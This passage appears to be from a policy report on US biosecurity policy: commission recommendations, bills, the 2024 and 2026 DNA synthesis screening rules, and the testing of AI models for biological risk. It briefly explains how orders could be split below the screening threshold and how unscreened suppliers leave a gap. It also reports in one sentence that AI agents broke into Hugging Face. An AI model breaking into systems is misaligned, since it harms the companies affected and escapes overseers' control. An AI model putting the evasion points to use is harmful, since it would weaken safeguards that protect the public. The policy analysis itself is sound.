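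In a report on its fiscal 2027 bills, the House Appropriations Committee recognized the importance of central coordination and, as a cheaper first step, directed the White House budget office to report on biotechnology spending across the government and on gaps and overlaps in regulation. Committee reports are not statutes, but agencies usually follow them because they need money from the same committee the next year. NSCEB overstated the force of such language when it told readers that it carries the weight of law once the bill leaves committee.

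Members of Congress have also proposed smaller versions of the idea. In August, Representatives Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the BEDROCK Act. It would put one senior Commerce Department official in charge of the country's competitiveness in biological manufacturing, without creating a White House office.

### The $15 billion

Congress has not provided the $15 billion the commission requested, and the commission was still promoting the request in July 2026. Spread evenly over five years, the money would come to $3 billion a year, or about 0.3 percent of the amount in the fiscal 2026 defense act. Even so, appropriators would have to fit it within limits that already force them to turn down other programs.

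The commission responds to the objection about cost mainly by arguing that public money would attract private investment. Its proposed Independence Investment Fund would buy shares in technology companies that strengthen national and economic security, with biotechnology as a priority. The government could earn its money back, which it can't do with a grant, but it could also lose it, and some conservatives object to the government picking companies to own. Representative Pete Sessions, a Texas Republican, sponsored the fund as an amendment to the fiscal 2027 defense bill with only two cosponsors, Bice and the Democrat Deborah Ross of North Carolina.

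At a Senate hearing on August 4, 2026, Alan Palkowitz of the Indiana Biosciences Research Institute called the supplier limits a necessary defensive measure and asked for the matching "offensive" strategy he thought was missing, made up of infrastructure, regional hubs and incentives for investors, according to MassBio's *CEO Innovation Policy Update 08.06.26* (2026). His testimony fits the pattern of what Congress enacted. Restricting Chinese suppliers requires little new federal spending, although companies must pay to replace them, while building American alternatives needs appropriations.

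Congress has supported some smaller items. For instance, the House committee's fiscal 2027 defense spending report includes extra money for biotechnology programs, though it too was at the committee stage. None of the additions it lists is for screening DNA or testing AI models.

### The critical-infrastructure bills

In Recommendation 2.4a, NSCEB asked the government to treat biotechnology facilities and biological data as critical infrastructure, a label that brings federal help with security. The commission acknowledged in *Protect Critical Biotechnology Infrastructure* that a presidential directive already covers health care, agriculture, chemicals and other related sectors. It argued that these categories miss much of biotechnology and that the government does not adequately protect the facilities or the data.

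Khanna submitted the idea as two amendments to the fiscal 2027 defense bill, one for facilities and one for genetic data, with no listed cosponsors. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reported that the commission announced two standalone bills on September 24, 2026. Both would give duties to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect important networks and facilities.

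Bills introduced in late September of an election year have only a few working weeks before that Congress ends, and are unlikely to pass unless leaders attach them to a larger measure. That timing is enough to explain why these bills have not become law, so their lack of progress is not good evidence of opposition.

Better security could reduce biological risk in a few cases, such as when a thief tries to steal data useful for designing a pathogen or a hacker tries to take control of automated equipment. The bills would not address legitimate customers who misuse a service.

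### Surveillance and research cuts

The sharpest attack on the plan from the right was *Congressional Panel Charts Path to Biosecurity State* in The New American, a magazine affiliated with the far-right John Birch Society. The magazine objected to the critical-infrastructure label, the plan for federal pilot factories and the military's use of biology. It suspected that simpler regulation would mainly help mRNA treatments and genetically modified crops, and it feared that the government would use biological danger to justify more control over people's lives.

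The enacted sections give little support to fears of government surveillance. The supplier limits restrict purchases, and section 246 calls for reports and proposals. The critical-infrastructure bills would protect existing data without requiring the government to collect more. The Web of Biological Data deserves closer attention on privacy because it would connect datasets held in different places. Wastewater testing is also a form of surveillance, although a sample usually mixes material from many people and the House pilot would cover only military sites. Clear limits on the use of human genetic data would address more of the concern than assurances about the government's intentions.

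Scientists object instead to cuts in research funding. In 2025, after the commission had drafted much of its plan, the Trump administration canceled research grants and tried to cap the overhead costs it pays to universities. A country that cuts basic research will have fewer discoveries to turn into products, however many pilot factories it builds. Cuts could also reduce the number of biologists available to test AI models or judge whether a DNA order is dangerous.

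The commission responded by arguing for reform as well as money. In November 2025 it published a paper on how to improve the American scientific system, and Young and Rozo later wrote an article about federal support for discovery. Congress responded more concretely in section 230 of the fiscal 2026 act, which stops the Defense Department from changing universities' overhead rates without consulting them. But the section applies only to that department, and other agencies fund most federal biology research.

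On September 9, 2026, Babin and McCormick of the House Science Committee sent their letters about biotechnology and biosecurity to Energy Secretary Chris Wright, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya and Brian Stone, the acting head of the National Science Foundation. Their three agencies would have to carry out much of the plan's work on research and data. The replies could show which recommendations the agencies have acted on under existing law and where they lack the staff or money to act.

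## What presidents ordered on DNA screening and biological AI risk

Presidents of both parties have supported DNA screening. The Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research money in 2024, and in November 2026 the Trump administration replaced those rules with stricter ones that kept the condition. The two presidents agreed much less on AI models. President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results, and President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

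Executive policy is a useful test of agreement because a new president can easily drop a predecessor's policy, so keeping it is a choice, especially when the predecessor came from the other party. But this shows only what the president's own officials want, since Congress does not have to vote on it.

### The 2023 order on AI and the 2024 framework

Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, addressed biological risk in both AI model training and DNA orders. It required the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a framework for screening DNA orders, and required agencies that fund life sciences research to make their grant recipients follow it. Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI* quoted an official explanation that this would create "powerful incentives" for screening. A president can attach conditions to grants without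 a new law but has much less power over a company that takes no federal money.

OSTP released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) on April 29, presenting it as a way to manage the risks of AI while gaining its benefits in biology. Grant recipients could buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from companies that followed the framework. Those companies had to check orders and customers, report suspicious ones, keep records, protect their data and attest that they were complying. Synthesizer makers could attest by posting a statement on a public website, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024).

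According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025), screening software checked each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. A stretch counted as a sequence of concern if its closest known match was a federally regulated pathogen or toxin. The center noted one exception, for sequences identical to those in an unregulated organism. This spares researchers much trouble, because dangerous microbes share many harmless genes with their relatives.

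The Biden framework was due to address the weakness of such lists on October 13, 2026. From that date, the stretches would shrink to 50 nucleotides, and suppliers would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram 2026), a legal commentary published 11 days before the change, pointed out that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised suppliers.

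### The Trump order of May 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research, on May 5, 2025. It gave OSTP 90 days to "revise or replace" the 2024 framework. The replacement was to encourage "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, according to the text quoted in Rutgers' *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids*. OSTP had used the same three adjectives under Biden. Officials may have copied them out of habit, but they were replacing a Democratic policy and could have set a different goal.

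Biden's officials presented DNA screening as protection against the misuse of AI, while Trump's order was mostly about dangerous virus research, especially gain-of-function experiments. Screening could therefore appeal to people who worry about laboratory research but have no opinion on AI.

Franz thought the Trump order sped up a transition that began with voluntary federal guidance in 2010, because it told OSTP to add enforcement. The order also called for a strategy on screening outside federally funded research, and for a legislative proposal if the government lacked the legal authority it needed. So the administration recognized early that grant conditions would not cover all buyers.

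Outside groups tried to shape the replacement. Mackelprang (2025) compiled expert advice for EBRC, a group of engineering biologists, in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*. The paper recommended that grant recipients buy only from suppliers that had passed an independent test of their screening by January 1, 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted Congress to put the funding condition into law. Its *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) warned that "policy whiplash between administrations" could weaken suppliers' incentive to invest in screening.

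### What the AI Action Plan added

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, shortly before the 90 days ran out. The plan is best known for promoting American AI and removing regulation, but a short section on biosecurity warned that AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens. The Biden administration had given the same reason for screening.

The plan called for every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, with enforcement instead of voluntary attestation. It also called for suppliers to share information about fraudulent or malicious customers, since one company may see nothing wrong with a buyer another has already turned away. Under the plan, CAISI would work with security agencies and research institutions to test AI models for national security risks.

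### What the November 2026 policy requires

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the policy applies to anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient. They may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers, only from certified "Adherent Suppliers".

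To qualify, a supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that NIST has verified, verify its customers, and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the method for recognizing them, and red-team screeners and suppliers. Verified screeners must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers report concerns they can't resolve.

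The threshold determines how finely an attacker would have to divide a gene to avoid the check. Ignoring overlaps, a 1,200-nucleotide gene could be split into seven pieces shorter than 200 nucleotides, but keeping every piece under 50 would take at least 25, which means more work and more chances of a mistake. Kevin Esvelt of MIT still considered the threshold a weakness because orders can be split, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting by *Science*.

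The biosecurity nonprofit Sentinel Bio had a similar concern. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) called NSTM-6 a big step but wrote that gene-length screening is not enough on its own, because new techniques can assemble genomes from short pieces. They also thought AI agents could defeat many current screening methods unless developers keep updating those methods.

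NSTM-6 goes further than the Biden framework on benchtop machines. A new machine must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. This requirement is one of the few safeguards that would apply to an AI system acting without a human attacker, because the machine would block a dangerous sequence whether the instruction came from a scientist or from software using that scientist's account.

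Machines already in laboratories are a gap in this protection. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said that many could still be misused, and 王 reported that the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy them back. Gronvall also pointed out that researchers can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch. Someone who already has a dangerous organism may never need to order anything that a supplier would check.

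A research institution that violates the policy could lose funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to payment under the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the government, so an institution that violates the policy while claiming federal money could also face a fraud case.

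The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days and come into full force in October 2027. NIST already has a program on this subject, described in its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, but its new duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford said that NIST has a lot to do in very little time and may not get the money. If it has verified only a few screeners by October 2027, laboratories could have trouble finding suppliers, or the government could have to postpone the deadline.

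### Two buyers with the same order

Suppose in November 2027 two American laboratories each want the same 1,200-nucleotide gene from a regulated virus. One is at a university with a federal life sciences grant. The other belongs to a start-up funded only by private investors.

The university must use an Adherent Supplier. The order is far longer than 50 nucleotides, so the supplier runs it through a verified screener, which flags the gene and reports it to the authorities. The supplier verifies the customer before deciding whether to make the DNA, and keeps the record until at least 2035. If a researcher uses an uncertified supplier instead, the whole university may lose its funding.

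The start-up can send the same order to any company willing to take it. NSTM-6 doesn't require an Adherent Supplier to screen the start-up's order, though the supplier may do so anyway, since one procedure for everyone could be simpler than sorting customers by funding source. The start-up could also use a supplier that serves only private customers and does no screening. That supplier could make and ship the gene without breaking the policy, and the start-up has no federal grant to lose.

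A supplier that skips screening may also win the order by charging less, as Gammack warned. If screening adds $10 to a $100 order, the university has to pay $10 more than the start-up. NSTM-6 is meant to be implemented in a way that "encourages its applicability" to all orders, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative found no details or enforcement to support this.

It isn't clear how many orders fall into this gap. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies* said experts had expected the 2024 framework to affect a significant portion of the market. But that estimate left out biotechnology research on products such as fuels, textiles and perfumes, and the federal share of that work is uncertain. A determined attacker would look for an uncovered supplier, however small its share of the market.

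Congress could close the gap by placing the duty on the supplier, as S. 3741 would. The start-up's order would then go through the same checks as the university's. Congress could also make the rule harder to undo, since a future president can rewrite or withdraw NSTM-6.

### What the two administrations shared

| | Biden framework, 2024 | Trump policy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same group, including subrecipients |
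| Proof that a supplier complies | The supplier's own attestation | Certification, with red-teaming by NIST |
| Screening software | Supplier's choice, using NIST standards where available | Must be verified by NIST |
| Shortest sequence checked | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| What counts as dangerous | Closest match to a regulated agent; function added in October 2026 | List and method maintained by NIST |
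| Customer checks | Required | Required, under NIST standards |
| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale | New machines must also refuse unauthorized jobs |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Verified screeners report them too |
| Records | Required | Required for at least eight years |
| Penalties | Left to agencies' grant terms | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility, possible fraud liability |
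| Buyers without federal money | Not covered | Not covered, though encouraged |

Both administrations used research funding to influence suppliers, and both wanted checks on customers as well as sequences. The 50-nucleotide threshold, the most specific number in the Trump policy, was already on the Biden administration's schedule. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office, shows that screening was already a funding condition in 2024, although 王 described the new policy as turning a voluntary practice into a requirement. The main changes are in punishment and verification, where the Trump administration added a way to check suppliers' claims.

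This is strong evidence that executive officials from rival parties agreed, because the second group made the rule tougher when it could have let it lapse. Mehta and Hopkins attributed the political momentum for screening to shared national security concerns, industry support for binding rules and biosecurity incidents, none of which depends on which party holds the White House.

### What the 15-month delay says about priority

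OSTP had three months to produce the replacement framework, which was due on August 3, 2025, but released it 15 months late. In the meantime, suppliers had an old framework that the government had promised to replace but that was still scheduled to change in October 2026.

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argued that the administration had "largely" stopped paying attention to biosecurity after the order. It suggested that interest had revived partly because OpenAI's AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The policy's late date fits that account, but the delay may also have come from its content, since a policy with verified software, government tests and financial penalties takes longer to write than one based on suppliers' own statements.

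The same order also required new rules on high-risk biological research within 120 days. The government's policy is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sets penalties similar to those in NSTM-6. The administration was late with both sets of rules, but it finished the research rules first even though the screening deadline was earlier. This suggests that screening had a lower priority, but not that the administration opposed it, since it could have dropped screening altogether.

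### What each administration asked about AI models

Biden's 2023 order required companies to tell the Commerce Department about models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Biological design tools usually need much less computing power than chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed nearly all of them. Companies also had to share the results of red-teaming, including tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain. The order did not let the government stop a release, but it demanded more of developers than either commission has.

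That requirement ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Commerce Department's testing office survived, and the administration renamed it CAISI that June. The action plan then had CAISI work with developers to evaluate their leading models for national security risks, including biological ones. The plan did not require developers to report results or submit models, a gap the Biodefense Commission was still pointing out a year later.

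The July 2026 research policy also touches on AI, as Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported. But the policy regulates research and the institutions that carry it out. A university might have to consider whether an AI-assisted experiment is too dangerous, while the company that built the AI model would have no duty to test it.

The two administrations agreed on DNA screening but only partly on AI models. Both wanted a government office that could test models for biological danger, but they disagreed about whether companies should have to share what they know. The 2023 order covered both DNA screening and mandatory reports from developers. Trump's officials reworked the screening policy and dropped the reporting requirement. Screening could also be justified on laboratory safety grounds, which didn't depend on regulating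 AI. Mandatory reporting had no such separate justification, and it conflicted with Trump's promise to remove barriers to American AI.

### The Biotechnology Commission's recommendations in executive policy

The Biotechnology Commission's tallies cover executive actions as well as laws, and nine of its recommendations reportedly appear in executive actions. Recommendation 4.4a, on safe and responsible biotechnology research, is the clearest match on biosecurity. NSTM-6 directs the Commerce Department, through NIST, to set standards and test suppliers. This is close to the role the commission wanted for its proposed Commerce entity, but it comes without a new office or assured funding. Since 4.4a is the action plan's only top priority on preventing harm, most of the nine probably have little to do with misuse.

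The July 2026 research policy only partly reflects the commission's thinking. It moves away from lists of dangerous organisms toward judging the risk of each project, which addresses one of the commission's complaints. But the commission had also criticized moratoria, and the administration banned funding for a whole category of experiments and reserved review for cases that might fall outside it.

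## Whether the commissions produced the agreement

The idea of mandatory DNA screening predates both commissions, and lawmakers from both parties had asked for it a year before the Biotechnology Commission published its action plan. So the commission did not create the agreement on screening, but it helped gather support and probably supplied one part of S. 3741, the review of how the government oversees biological risk. There has been little agreement on model evaluation for either commission to have produced.

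### Telling influence from timing

When a bill matches a commission's recommendation, the commission may have created support for the idea, gathered support that already existed, or only taken credit. It is hardest to prove that a commission created support, because that requires evidence that people changed their minds.

Jordan Tama of American University documents one such case in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011). President George W. Bush set up the Robb-Silberman Commission in 2004 after inspectors found no banned weapons in Iraq. The commission proposed merging three FBI divisions into a national security service, partly under the budget authority of the director of national intelligence. Officials told Tama that the White House had not considered such a large change before the report. Bush ordered the change over the FBI director's opposition, and a senior FBI official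 agreed that the commission was the reason.

If a commission only gathered support, the proposals and many of their supporters should have existed before its report, and the coalition should have become larger or better organized afterward. Credit-taking is the most likely explanation when a bill had already made progress and no one but the commission connects it to the report. A bill that appears after a report fits all three explanations. H.R. 3029, for instance, came three weeks after the action plan, but Mehta and Hopkins list its forerunner from August 2024.

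### Screening proposals before the commissions' reports

In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed screening every order for synthetic DNA. A clearinghouse would investigate suspicious orders and look for related ones at other suppliers, much as S. 3741 would do for split orders. In 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended mandatory screening standards and said recipients of federal money should use only suppliers that complied. Biden adopted that condition in 2024, and Trump kept it in 2026. Epstein and colleagues describe both proposals and trace the subject through to S. 3741, but they don't credit either commission.

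Officials chose voluntary guidance because they could update it easily and would not need to build a regulatory system. The states did not fill the regulatory gap. A 2021 Maryland bill would have fined uncertified suppliers up to $1,000 a day, but it never reached a floor vote. A technology industry group opposed it, partly because it wanted federal rules instead of a patchwork of state ones. Researchers kept pressing the issue. In February 2023, Williams and Kane published five policy recommendations in *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*.

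Two Senate bills followed in July 2023. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the stronger one, the U.S. Senate's *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* (2023). It would have had the health department require screening, verify that suppliers and equipment makers complied, and bar recipients of federal funds from buying from those that didn't. S. 3741 has the same three elements but assigns them to the Commerce Department. Anna Eshoo sponsored the House version, which had two Democratic cosponsors, according to The Lobby News' *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* (2023).

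The bipartisan bill, the U.S. Senate's *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act* (2023), was more limited. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wanted the health department to update its guidance, maintain a list of dangerous sequences and help suppliers that asked. Later that week the Senate health committee approved a screening provision that drew on Markey's bill, but the provision also called only for updated guidance, according to the Office of Senator Edward Markey's *HELP Committee Advances Senator Markey's Provisions to Guard Against Health Risks*. So in 2023 better screening already had support in both parties, but the bill to mandate screening had only Democratic sponsors.

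| Date | Step | Link to a commission |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2006 | Proposals from Church and the federal advisory board | None; both commissions came later |
| July 2023 | A mandatory bill from Markey and Eshoo; a guidance bill from Hickenlooper and Budd | Neither Senate text names one |
| October 2023 | Biden's order makes screening a condition of research money | None found; Markey linked it to his own bill |
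| April 2024 | Ten lawmakers call for mandatory screening; the White House issues its framework | Only the timing fits; both commissions published on screening that month |
| April 2025 | H.R. 3029, on voluntary standards | Only the timing fits |
| May 2025 | Trump's order on biological research | Only the timing fits |
| January 2026 | S. 3741, with mandatory screening | Biotechnology Commission endorsed it; outside groups credit the commission with part of it |
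| June 2026 | Open letter for mandatory screening | Biotechnology Commission promoted it |

### How a mandate became bipartisan

By January 2026 Cotton, a conservative Republican, was the lead sponsor of a mandate. The Biotechnology Commission had published its main report in the meantime, but so much else had happened that the report's effect is hard to isolate.

The April 2024 letter is the best evidence that bipartisan support came first. Five Republicans and five Democrats signed it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation describes it as a call for the White House to make screening mandatory. That same month, NSCEB's staff wrote in *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024) that experts had debated the subject for nearly two decades and that Congress and the executive branch were already working on it, which suggests that the staff did not think they were starting something new.

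The staff also doubted how much a mandate would achieve. They thought US legislation would set a valuable precedent but could push customers and suppliers toward countries without rules. They also expected that a sophisticated attacker could make DNA without a commercial supplier. NSCEB's *Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security* (June 2024) left open whether the government or another body, such as a public-private partnership, should coordinate the work. The commission therefore took a firmer position when it endorsed S. 3741 in 2026 than its staff had taken two years earlier. Markey, Eshoo and the ten letter writers had all reached that position before the commission did.

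Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on screening between 2022 and January 2026, compared with three from 2006 to 2018. Nine of the 18 came before April 2024, when the commission's staff published their first paper on the subject, so activity had increased before the commission joined in. Two of the other nine are the commission's own documents, which shouldn't count as signs of its influence. Mehta and Hopkins also count a letter the same as an executive order, so their list measures activity better than support.

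Mehta and Hopkins explain the increase using political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policy changes when a recognized problem, a workable solution and favorable politics coincide. They say the pandemic, AI and laboratory reconstructions of viruses made the problem prominent, and that the solution came from years of industry practice. They mention the Biodefense Commission among the political influences. On this account, each commission was one contributor among many. The theory is more useful for describing such a moment afterward than for showing whether it would have come without a particular contributor.

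### What the commissions probably added

The Biotechnology Commission is more likely to be the source of the part of S. 3741 that would have the White House review federal oversight and plan how to consolidate it. Neither of the 2023 Senate bills contains a similar provision. Americans for Responsible Innovation credits the commission with this idea, but the Markey-Eshoo bill with first proposing mandatory standards.

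Evans and colleagues also trace the bill partly to the commission, but Sam Weiss Evans is not neutral. The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists him as representing the commission at a Capitol Hill discussion with Young, so he may know better than most where the text came from, but he also has a reason to think well of the commission's work. Americans for Responsible Innovation agrees with him on this point, so the claim doesn't rest on his word alone. The sponsors' announcement, from Senator Tom Cotton's office, lists the commission among the bill's endorsers, which is evidence that the commission supported the bill, but not that it wrote the text.

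The commission's influence is easier to trace outside biosecurity. The four lawmakers on the commission introduced the coordination office bill themselves. In November 2025 other members of Congress proposed a national center to help companies manufacture biological drugs, and NSCEB's *Bipartisan Senate and House Members Introduce Legislation to Boost American Biotech Manufacturing* (2025) described the bill as "inspired by" the action plan. That wording comes from the commission's own website, but it directly identifies the source of the idea, whereas the commission's tallies only count provisions that "reflect" its recommendations.

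Policymakers seem to have influenced the Biodefense Commission more than it influenced them. Eshoo sponsored the mandatory screening bill in 2023, two years before she joined the commission, so the commission did not persuade her to support screening. The commission's April 2024 blueprint asked Congress to make grant recipients use suppliers that screen, but Biden had ordered the same condition six months earlier.

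### Model evaluation

Others had also acted on AI models before the commissions did. In July 2023 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (*Center for Health Security applauds the introduction of 2 critical bills*, 2023) welcomed the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, which had sponsors from both parties in both chambers. As its title suggests, the bill was about assessing the danger, not restricting models. Biden's order that October required developers to share their test results. Three months later, the Biotechnology Commission's staff proposed their voluntary assessment group.

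The strongest later proposals were the Hawley-Blumenthal bill on testing and section 1654 of the Senate committee's defense bill. Neither has a clear link to the commissions, and the Biotechnology Commission has not taken credit for section 1654. The Biodefense Commission asked for secure testing facilities in July 2026, a month after the Senate committee approved the defense bill.

### What research says about commissions in general

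Many people in Washington believe that commission reports gather dust. Tama tested that belief on all 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. In *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, the chapter with his statistical analysis, he used two measures of impact and tested three conditions that he expected to increase it:

- Congress or the executive branch formed the commission in response to a crisis, which he defined as a disaster or a government scandal.
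- The executive branch created it, since it can appoint members faster and with less partisanship.
- The commission had a narrow mandate, which makes unanimous agreement easier.

The evidence matched Tama's expectations. A crisis can produce reform by itself, so he also needed to study eight commissions on terrorism in detail. Statistics can show that commissions formed after disasters are followed by more change, but learning whether a commission changed what the government did requires interviews and records. Tama later extended the data to January 2009 in *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009*.

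Tama argued that a commission's influence comes mainly from political credibility and less from expertise. When respected people from both parties unanimously endorse a proposal, they signal to elected officials that it is sound and safe to support. This fits the gathering explanation well, because a senator who already favors DNA screening doesn't need a commission to explain it but may find a bipartisan endorsement useful in persuading colleagues.

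Other scholars have reached different conclusions, partly because they measured different things. Tama cites Thomas Wolanin, who found that about half of 99 commissions had an important recommendation acted on, and Amy Zegart, who found that the government did not carry out most proposals from intelligence commissions in the decade before September 11, 2001. Both findings can be right. If Congress adopted one major proposal out of a commission's 49, the commission would count as a success by Wolanin's standard, even though only 2 percent of its proposals had been adopted.

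Tama's conditions suggest that the Biotechnology Commission would have limited influence, because Congress created it, gave it 12 broad topics and was not responding to a particular disaster or scandal. Yet parts of 25 of its recommendations have become law. One explanation is that competition with China puts steady pressure on lawmakers, as a crisis does briefly. Another is that enactment is an easier test of influence than Tama's, since many provisions order studies or only partly reflect a recommendation. The first explanation fits what Congress accepted from the plan, because the limits on Chinese suppliers became binding law while the only top priority on preventing harm did not.

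The Biodefense Commission falls outside Tama's definition, which covers only temporary bodies that Congress or the executive branch created. It also lacks an official sponsor that has promised to consider its advice. But it isn't limited to a single final report, so it can wait for a crisis and publish again when lawmakers are attentive.

### The Solarium and AI commissions

Two newer commissions are closer models for the Biotechnology Commission than most of those Tama studied. Congress created both in the defense act for fiscal 2019. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission examined how to defend the country against cyberattacks and reported in March 2020. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, published its final report a year later.

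| | Cyberspace Solarium Commission | AI commission | Biotechnology Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting lawmakers | Four, including both chairs | None | Four, including the chair |
| Draft bill text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Work after the main report | Continued, then moved to a private successor | Closed within months; a private successor took on some staff | Continued for more than a year |
| Proposals adopted | Most of 82 carried out or nearly so, by its successor's count | Some in the defense acts for fiscal 2021 and 2022; no comparable share | Parts of 25 enacted, by its own count |

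The shares are not directly comparable. The Solarium count includes agency actions and recommendations nearing completion, while the Biotechnology Commission's figure covers provisions that became law. The AI commission issued proposals in several interim reports as well as its final one, so its total depends on which reports a reader includes.

The Solarium Commission challenges Tama's theory. It had a broad subject, Congress created it, and no single disaster prompted it, but within a year of its report Congress had enacted many of its proposals, including a national cyber director in the White House. The lawmakers who served on it could press colleagues on the committees that wrote the defense bill, and its staff could supply draft text. The AI commission got proposals into law without any sitting lawmakers as members, so such members are not essential. Having draft text ready in time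 for the annual defense bill may matter more. Three cases on three different subjects are too few to separate these effects.

The AI commission also raised AI-enabled biological risk before either of the two commissions in this report discussed it in detail. In its 2021 report, it warned that AI might help someone engineer a pathogen to be more lethal or to target people with a particular genetic profile, and it wanted national security agencies to give biosecurity more attention. ChatGPT was still more than a year away, and the commission was concerned about AI helping to design pathogens, not about chatbots coaching novices.

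### Whether sitting lawmakers made the difference

The four lawmakers on the Biotechnology Commission can introduce its proposals themselves, while the Biodefense Commission has to find a sponsor for each of its own. The Biodefense Commission has still had some success. Congress required a national biodefense strategy in the defense act for fiscal 2017, about a year after the panel's first blueprint called for one.

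Differences in membership could explain why the two commissions' overall records differ, but so could the Biotechnology Commission's ties to the armed services committees and its focus on China.

Having sitting lawmakers as commissioners gives little advantage on proposals to prevent misuse. Cotton and Klobuchar, who introduced the main Senate screening bill, are not on the commission, and commissioners Young and Padilla had not cosponsored the bill three months later. Salinas and McCormick, who sponsored the only screening bill to pass a chamber, are not commissioners either. Eshoo was a sitting lawmaker when she proposed a screening mandate in 2023, and her bill never left committee. A seat in Congress helps a commissioner advance a proposal only if the commissioner chooses to use time and favors on it, and the Biotechnology Commission's lawmakers have used theirs mainly on industry, data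 and coordination.

### Agreement by leaving things out

Critics could argue that commissions agree because they avoid issues that divide their members. A unanimous report would then be weak evidence that the parties agree on hard questions. *Fixing the national security state*, a Cambridge thesis on commissions that investigate disasters, notes that critics often fault such bodies for incomplete or politically convenient accounts.

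Tama's theory helps explain why a commission might be tempted to leave out a disputed proposal. If a report's influence depends on unanimity, each member can threaten to dissent, and dropping the proposal may protect the others. The commission on the 2008 financial crisis examined what had caused the crisis, a question that divided the parties, and its final vote split along party lines. All six Democratic appointees voted for the report, according to Just Security.

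Both commissions said nothing about mandatory model testing, which is consistent with this criticism but doesn't prove that members disagreed. They may have thought the tests weren't good enough to require, or that the subject was someone else's responsibility. Drafts or minutes that recorded a dispute would be much better evidence.

Supporters of the commissions can reply that people can support the same measure for different reasons, as they did with DNA screening. Americans for Responsible Innovation backed S. 3741 because, as Rocco explained, AI makes dangerous sequences easier to design and obtain. Franz argued that universal screening would protect American leadership in a growing industry. Cotton wanted to keep American technology away from bad actors, and responsible suppliers want their competitors to bear the same costs. Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *Open Letter in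 Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* presented screening as "pro-AI and pro-safety". Suppliers would check orders the same way whichever argument had persuaded Congress.

This reply is convincing about the basic rule but less so about its details. Someone worried about AI-designed pathogens will want software that predicts what an unfamiliar sequence does, even if it flags more harmless orders. Someone mainly concerned with industry growth may prefer screening against a short list of known agents and faster approvals. They could vote for the same bill and then disagree when the Commerce Department writes the rules. The House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* promotes H.R. 3029 as biosecurity "without regulation", so some supporters of better screening don't yet accept the basic rule either.

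The reply doesn't help with model evaluation. Letting each commission member support testing for a different reason doesn't settle whether a company may refuse a test or whether a bad result should delay a release, because those questions are about the measure itself.
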